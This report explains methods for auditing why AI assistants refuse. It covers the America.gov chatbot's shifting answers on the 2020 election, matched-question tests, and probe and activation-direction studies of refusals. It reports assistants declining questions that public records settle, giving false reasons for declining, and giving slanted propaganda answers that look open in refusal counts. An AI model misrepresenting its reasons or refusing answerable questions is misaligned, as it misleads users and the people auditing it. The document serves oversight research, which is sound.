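Journalists came across a natural version of these tests when the Trump administration launched America.gov on September 29, 2026. The government website has a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. When a reporter asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. The next day, it responded to the same question by saying it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

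On that second day, the chatbot still checked another of Trump's claims. When asked whether the United States had its worst inflation ever under Joe Biden, it said no and cited the government's consumer price data.

Both questions concerned disputed claims by the president, and federal records could settle both. The records on the 2020 election were still available, so a lack of evidence is a poor explanation for the refusal. The inflation answer is also evidence against a general rule never to contradict Trump. Most likely, the assistant had a rule or learned tendency to refuse questions about elections as too political but answer questions about inflation statistics. But this comparison covers only two questions, and they differ in more than their subject.

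The change was also less orderly than the two dates suggest. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot had already begun refusing on September 29, while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. At about 9:15 the next morning, it refused to tell Lotz who had won in 2020. It also refused to answer a colleague in New Jersey, but told another in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz's questions again.

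Nobody has confirmed the cause. The experts Lotz consulted suggested several:

- Someone may have changed the system prompt.
- The questions may have been close to the limit of what the model considered too political, so that chance decided each reply.
- Gemini and Grok may have handled the same question differently.
- Some users may have received stored replies, which America.gov says it can keep for up to two hours.

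Stored replies could explain brief differences between users, but they could not by themselves explain a mixture of answers and refusals that lasted from one afternoon to the next morning. Chance could explain the mixture, but only if the model already had some standard for what was too political. Most of these explanations therefore still involve a policy, whether trained or added. It is still unknown whether anyone changed that policy after the launch, and why.

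The White House said only that it would continue to update the site to provide accurate information. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have needed to ask the same election and economic questions from the same accounts many times a day, starting at the launch.

### Varying the language, date and access route

A topic rule may work differently in different languages. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests to the Chinese models in Chinese, the gap in open refusals between requests about China and those about foreign democracies fell from 62 to 18 points. Much of the resistance instead took the form of deflecting or heavily qualified replies, which made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting these replies as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese to 32 points. An audit that looked only for open refusals would have overestimated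 how willing these models were to help in Chinese.

The pages available to a search assistant vary with the language of the question. An assistant may decline a question in Hindi because it found fewer useful pages, not because a stricter rule applies. Giving it accurate translations of the same pages in each language removes that difference.

Comparisons over time need a neutral topic as well. Suppose an assistant's refusals about candidates rise from 10% to 50% after an update, while its refusals about museum directors rise from 4% to 14%. The update seems to have made the assistant more cautious in general, so the increase specific to candidates is

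(50 − 10) − (14 − 4) = 30 points

This calculation assumes that the two rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount. That assumption is easier to defend if they moved together before the update. A later fall in refusals would not prove that the company had lifted a restriction, because slanted answers may have replaced the refusals.

Comparing access routes can help show which layer of policy a rule comes from. The table applies when the researcher uses the same model version, questions and pages each time.

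| Where the assistant declines | Where it answers | Likely location of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | Developer interface | The product's instructions or filters |
| Product and developer interface | A downloaded copy of the model | The provider's filters |
| All three | Nowhere | The model's training |

The last two rows apply only to models whose parameters the public can download. Outsiders can't always confirm that a company uses the same version of a model in its product and its developer interface, so they could mistake an unannounced difference between versions for a rule in the product.

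Liu and colleagues sent their requests with only the provider's default system prompt, so they could not separate what the models had learned in training from filters the provider had added. They also tested two small downloadable models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which together refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of those about other places. This gap suggests that training can produce some of the pattern, but only one of the two models is Chinese, and neither is a copy of the larger models in the main comparison.

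### Supplying the documents directly

When an assistant runs its own searches, a refusal on a restricted topic is hard to interpret. The search engine may have returned weak pages, a filter may have removed the good ones, or the model may have declined even though it had enough evidence. Turning search off and supplying the pages removes the first two explanations. Dai and colleagues took this approach furthest by asking models to repeat Wikipedia pages, which requires no outside evidence.

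When a question has an answer, the researcher should first confirm that the supplied pages settle it. People who haven't seen the assistant's reply can check this, so that a refusal doesn't influence their judgement. The pages should also state the answer about equally clearly for both topics. If the answer about the candidate is in a footnote and the one about the museum director is in a headline, the difference in refusals may come from the assistant missing the footnote rather than from a policy.

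A tester can then ask the same question with search on. If the assistant answers from the supplied pages but declines when it searches for itself, the search step is probably the cause. The index may lack the relevant pages, or a rule may block certain sites. A list of the retrieved pages would help to distinguish the two, but providers don't always disclose one.

Supplying documents can also hide a rule that applies only during a search. An assistant may block election sites in its search tool yet discuss the same sites when a user pastes in their text. A pasted page may also contain a word that triggers a filter when the question alone would not.

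Some refusals are hard to classify even when the chatbot has good pages. Google said that its AI Mode failed to name the winner of the 2020 election because a check against particular records had failed. If so, AI Mode might have declined even with a certified result in its context window, and the four-cell test would have indicated a policy. That would be partly right, because a rule required confirmation from those records, but the rule governed which evidence counts rather than whether to discuss the election. Google could have fixed the problem by completing the records.

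### Why the stated reason is weak evidence

The reason an assistant gives for declining may not be the real one, as when GPT-4.1 gave the length of a Wikipedia page as its reason. Asking the assistant may therefore not settle the question, though it would be much easier than testing from outside.

America.gov's explanations were no more reliable. The chatbot told Lotz that it answered questions about official information but not election results, on the same morning that it gave Lotz's colleague the result. When Axios asked about its restrictions, it said it could not share its internal instructions. Even if it had recited instructions, they would have needed confirmation from another source, because a model can generate false ones.

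Researchers can use the four-cell test to check stated reasons against the evidence. Suppose that in 12 of the 20 refusals about candidates in the invented example, the assistant said that the pages did not contain the answer. The pages did contain it, so all 12 reasons were false. The assistant may have overlooked the answer in some cases, but it declined only 2 of the 50 matching questions about museum directors, so oversight would probably explain about 2 of the 12.

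Stated reasons are still useful for deciding what to test next. If an assistant declines a question about a candidate and says the pages it found are too old, a researcher can supply newer pages and ask again. If it then says the sources are not official enough, the researcher can add an official record. An assistant that keeps declining and gives a new reason each time is probably not declining because of the evidence.

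## What a model's internals show about the reason for a refusal

Asking an assistant matched questions can reveal only differences between its replies. Researchers who can download a model can also examine the numbers it computes before it replies, and check whether those numbers differ between refusals for lack of evidence and refusals under a rule.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's activations. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. Researchers usually read the activations at the last token of the prompt, because these reflect the whole prompt before the model starts its reply.

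Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a refusal direction, which points from the prompts a model answers to the prompts it refuses.

The same subtraction works for other kinds of refusal. Suppose each token had only two activations, and the averages were as follows:

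| Kind of refusal | Refused prompts | Similar prompts answered | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Safety | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

cosine = (3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.8

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. In this example, both kinds of refusal raise the first number by 3, but one raises the second number and the other lowers it. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

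A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "refusal" if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and should then test the probe on examples they left out.

### Refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In their worked example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number:

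| Prompt | Whose number | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | Decline, because the target is fictional |
| Knowledge control | The Library of Congress | Answer |
| Safety refusal | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | Decline, for privacy |
| Safety control | The building's management office | Answer |

They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further to make both kinds of refusal. They kept a set only if all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. At each layer, they calculated

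d(knowledge) = average of [h(knowledge refusal) − h(knowledge control)]

d(safety) = average of [h(safety refusal) − h(safety control)]

where h is the list of activations at the end of the prompt and the average runs over the 213 sets. The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, between a quarter and halfway through the layers. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, gave similar peaks of 0.78 and 0.72.

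The prompts in a set share most of their wording, which might have inflated the cosine. Subtracting the controls removes much of that effect. Son and colleagues also found that the activations for the two refusal prompts were less alike than those for the two controls, so shared wording is a poor explanation for the cosine.

When scaled to a length of 1, each direction also has a reported component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two. This figure follows from the cosine, since the component equals √((1 + cosine) ÷ 2), so it isn't further evidence of overlap. Even two unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0, would have a component of 0.71.

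Next, Son and colleagues trained probes to tell refusal prompts from their controls. The table gives the range across the six models, with 50% as chance:

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on knowledge prompts | Accuracy on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 94.7% to 96.2% | 58.0% to 63.1% |
| Safety refusals | 80.5% to 86.3% | 81.6% to 86.1% |

The safety probe worked about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, while the knowledge probe did little better than chance on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on what the two kinds have in common. Alternatively, the knowledge probe may have partly learned to recognise invented names, which the safety prompts do not contain. In either case, a probe trained on safety refusals cannot be used to detect policy refusals, because it also responds to knowledge refusals.

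A more direct test is to train a probe to distinguish the two kinds of refusal. Its AUC was only about 0.11 higher than with randomly shuffled labels. A probe that distinguished refusals of either kind from answers had an AUC about 0.45 above its own shuffled-label baseline. The models' activations therefore predict whether a model will refuse much better than they predict which kind of refusal it will give.

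The two kinds of refusal separated mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues took the part of the final layer's knowledge direction that the two kinds do not share, and measured how far each kind extended along it at every layer. Both values stayed near zero through most of the model and moved apart only at the end. Using the final layer as the reference could itself produce this pattern, but the separation still came late when they used other layers. They did not adjust for the length of the directions, which can vary between layers, so part of the late rise may reflect a difference in scale.

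The final-layer directions also made different words more likely. In the further-trained Llama model, the shared direction made "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. Compared with the safety direction, the knowledge direction made "based" and "presently" more likely and "legal" and "privacy" less likely. Son and colleagues conclude that a model commits to refusing before it specifies the grounds.

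### Why other studies find less overlap

In November 2026, Itai and colleagues published directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values, each calculated from 64 pairs of prompts built on shared templates. In Qwen3-4B, at the layers where each direction was most effective, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between knowledge and values, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and values. Random directions in the same model stayed within about 0.02 of zero, so the three directions overlap more than chance would explain, but far less than Son and colleagues found.

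Other researchers have found overlap ranging from almost none to a good deal. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, compared safety refusals with abstentions for lack of knowledge. Lim and colleagues combined three kinds of unanswerable question (missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises) into one abstention direction. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used impossible tasks in mathematics and code, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined.

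| Study | Models | Cosine with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Six, from three families | 0.70 to 0.79 at the peak layer |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 for knowledge, 0.09 for ambiguity |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Du and Hu | Eleven, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters | 0.09 on average |

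The choice of model does not explain the spread. For Gemma 2 9B, Son and colleagues report a peak of 0.71, while Aaliyan reports 0.12 at the layer where the safety direction was strongest.

The choice of prompts probably explains more. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that every model refused, so both of their directions include whatever a model computes when it is about to decline. Du and Hu compared possible tasks with impossible ones, regardless of how the model responded. Their probe separated the two with an average AUC of 0.94, but the models often answered the impossible tasks anyway, for example by giving 0 for an undefined cotangent. Their direction therefore represents whether a task is impossible rather than whether the model is about to refuse. A model's activations can contain a signal that a question has no answer even when that signal has no effect on the reply.

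The results also depend on the method of comparison. Du and Hu removed the variation that answerable prompts have in common, such as topic and format, before measuring the cosine. Without that step, the average cosine rose from 0.09 to 0.24 and the highest reached 0.78. Lim and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, and warn that their safety direction may partly reflect differences in subject. Itai and colleagues used shared templates to avoid this, but the lock-picking and meal-planning tutorials in their example still differ in subject.

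Evidential reasons for declining also differ from one another inside a model. Lim and colleagues combined three kinds of unanswerable question, but the directions for these kinds had cosines of only 0.24 to 0.57 with one another, no higher than the cosines between the combined direction and the safety direction. Itai and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were clearly separated in the middle layers, while ambiguous and clear questions were not. A detector that works well on safety refusals might therefore miss an abstention caused by an ambiguous question.

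*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) examined eleven kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each in the model's activations. Refusals based on safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to refusals of requests that were underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. The broad division between policy and evidence therefore has some basis in the activations, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it.

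### Questions that an image cannot answer

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence fixed and varied the instructions. They gave three models 900 questions about images that did not contain the answer. A language model then labelled each reply as an attempted answer, an evidence-based refusal, a safety refusal or a refusal with no clear reason.

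An instruction to refuse when the image lacked sufficient evidence raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. But an instruction to refuse any request that "should not be answered", which did not mention evidence, also raised it by 18 to 41 points. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed the type of reply for 21% to 32% of the questions, even though the image, question and wording stayed the same. If the model had detected the missing evidence, the order should not have affected its replies so much.

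The overall refusal rate did not reflect many of these changes. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse only harmful requests, the rate fell by just 1.6 percentage points, but 21.8% of the model's replies changed type.

Further training raised refusals much more, in some versions to nearly 100%. It also produced replies that both refused and attempted an answer, which made up as much as a third of one model's output. None of the trained models refused when asked simply to describe an image, so they had not learned to decline everything.

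Suresh and colleagues also derived a direction from each model's own refusals and answers. It was linked mostly to evidence-based refusals but also to refusals without a clear reason, and they caution against treating it as the model's representation of uncertainty. Their results support Du and Hu's distinction between recognising a problem and declining because of it. A refusal does not show that the model recognised the missing evidence, and a model that does recognise it may still answer.

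### When a perfect probe proves nothing

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on 24 prompts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and 24 control prompts. In all nine models, the probes separated the two groups perfectly at every layer tested. This does not prove that the models have a special representation of political sensitivity, because probes trained on Qwen3-8B also perfectly separated food from technology and geography from music. When Frank shuffled the political labels at random, a probe could still fit them perfectly from about the fourth layer onward.

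A probe can usually find weights that fit any labelling of 48 prompts because Qwen3-8B has 4,096 activations per token. If three points on a sheet of paper do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two, whatever the labels mean. With more dimensions, any split of a larger number of points can be separated in the same way.

A test on held-out prompts avoids this problem. Frank trained each probe on five political topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models, while shuffled labels gave about 50% on held-out prompts. The best-layer figures are optimistic because Frank chose the layer after seeing the results. For one model, GLM-4-9B, accuracy averaged 78.8% across a range of layers fixed in advance.

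A successful held-out test shows that a model represents political sensitivity, but it doesn't show that a rule acts on that representation. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99% on the test, although Frank found no sign that its training had installed a rule against these topics. So if a probe detects a sensitive subject when an assistant declines a question, the subject isn't necessarily the reason it declined.

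Better evidence comes from models that give information in some circumstances and withhold it in others. GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 English prompts about Chinese politics but declined questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. In experiments, altering activations has also led some models to output facts they otherwise withhold, which implies that the knowledge was present and a learned policy limited its use.

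Political refusals may also be largely separate from safety refusals inside a model. In four of the five models that Frank compared, the political and safety directions had a cosine close to zero. In GLM-4-9B, the cosine was 0.93 with a narrow set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader one. The cosine also depended on the number of prompts. In Yi-1.5-9B, it was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. If political and safety refusals are separate in most models, a detector trained on refusals of harmful requests could miss a rule against discussing an election.

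### Slanted answers instead of refusals

Frank tested several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models for slanted answers as well as refusals, using 16 Chinese prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the slant of the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Communist Party talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4.33 |
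| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The 2026 models would rank as the most open of the four in an audit that counted only refusals. They may be worse for users, though, because a refusal at least signals that something is missing. They were neutral on comparable Western subjects, such as the 1970 Kent State shootings, so they do not slant every political answer.

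The trend is less certain. Refusals rose before they fell, and the drop from 25% to 0% is a difference of four replies. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripts that the AI judge considered close to refusals. No person checked the scores of 5.00, but people reviewed 32 Chinese replies from Qwen2.5-7B and classed 94% of them as propaganda, so the evidence of slant in at least one of these models does not depend on an AI judge.

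Frank's work also includes a warning about using small tests to measure refusals or slant. Frank screened 46 models for censorship of Chinese political subjects compared with matching Western ones, first with eight prompts of each kind and then with 32. With eight prompts, a single reply changes a rate by 12.5 percentage points.

| Model | Gap with 8 prompts | Gap with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
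| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

The small screen had suggested that censorship was widespread and that Baidu's model censored Western subjects more than Chinese ones. In the larger screen, only four of the 38 models with usable results had a gap above 20 points.

AI judges can also be unreliable. Gemini labelled 43 of 96 replies as politically evasive, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14 and considered most of the other 29 partly factual or simply accurate. Gemini also produced the slant scores, so these may be too high. They are more useful for ranking models than for measuring how slanted each one is.

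### What access to the internals can settle

All of these methods require a model's parameters, which outsiders can download for Qwen or Llama but not for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies could run these tests on their models and publish the results, but outsiders would have to trust the results.

Software that acts outside the model also leaves no trace in the activations. For example, a probe of the model would probably have found nothing unusual when ChatGPT blocked the name "David Mayer". An operator's system prompt, however, can affect the activations because it enters the context window, but outsiders would need both the prompt and the parameters to reproduce its effect.

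Within these limits, researchers can use the methods to test general explanations for refusals. If a developer says its model declines questions about a protest because the model lacks the information, researchers can look for evidence that the model has it. They can also compare the average internal pattern for those refusals with the patterns for known safety refusals and known abstentions.

Explaining a single refusal is much harder. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 refusals are due to policy and the other 900 are due to insufficient evidence, and a probe identifies the reason correctly 80% of the time for each kind. The probe would correctly flag 80 of the policy refusals, but it would also flag 180 of the others as policy refusals, so only 80 of its 260 flags, or 31%, would be right. Son and colleagues got modest results when they trained a probe to separate the two kinds, which suggests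 that 80% may be too high.

None of these studies tested a probe on a deployed assistant that runs its own searches. Son and colleagues used single questions without documents, and their refusals for lack of knowledge mostly involved fictional or unverifiable subjects, not retrieved pages that had too little evidence. A more relevant test would use refusals whose cause researchers had already established by varying the topic and the evidence. It would also include rules set in a system prompt and score the probe only on subjects absent from the probe's training data.
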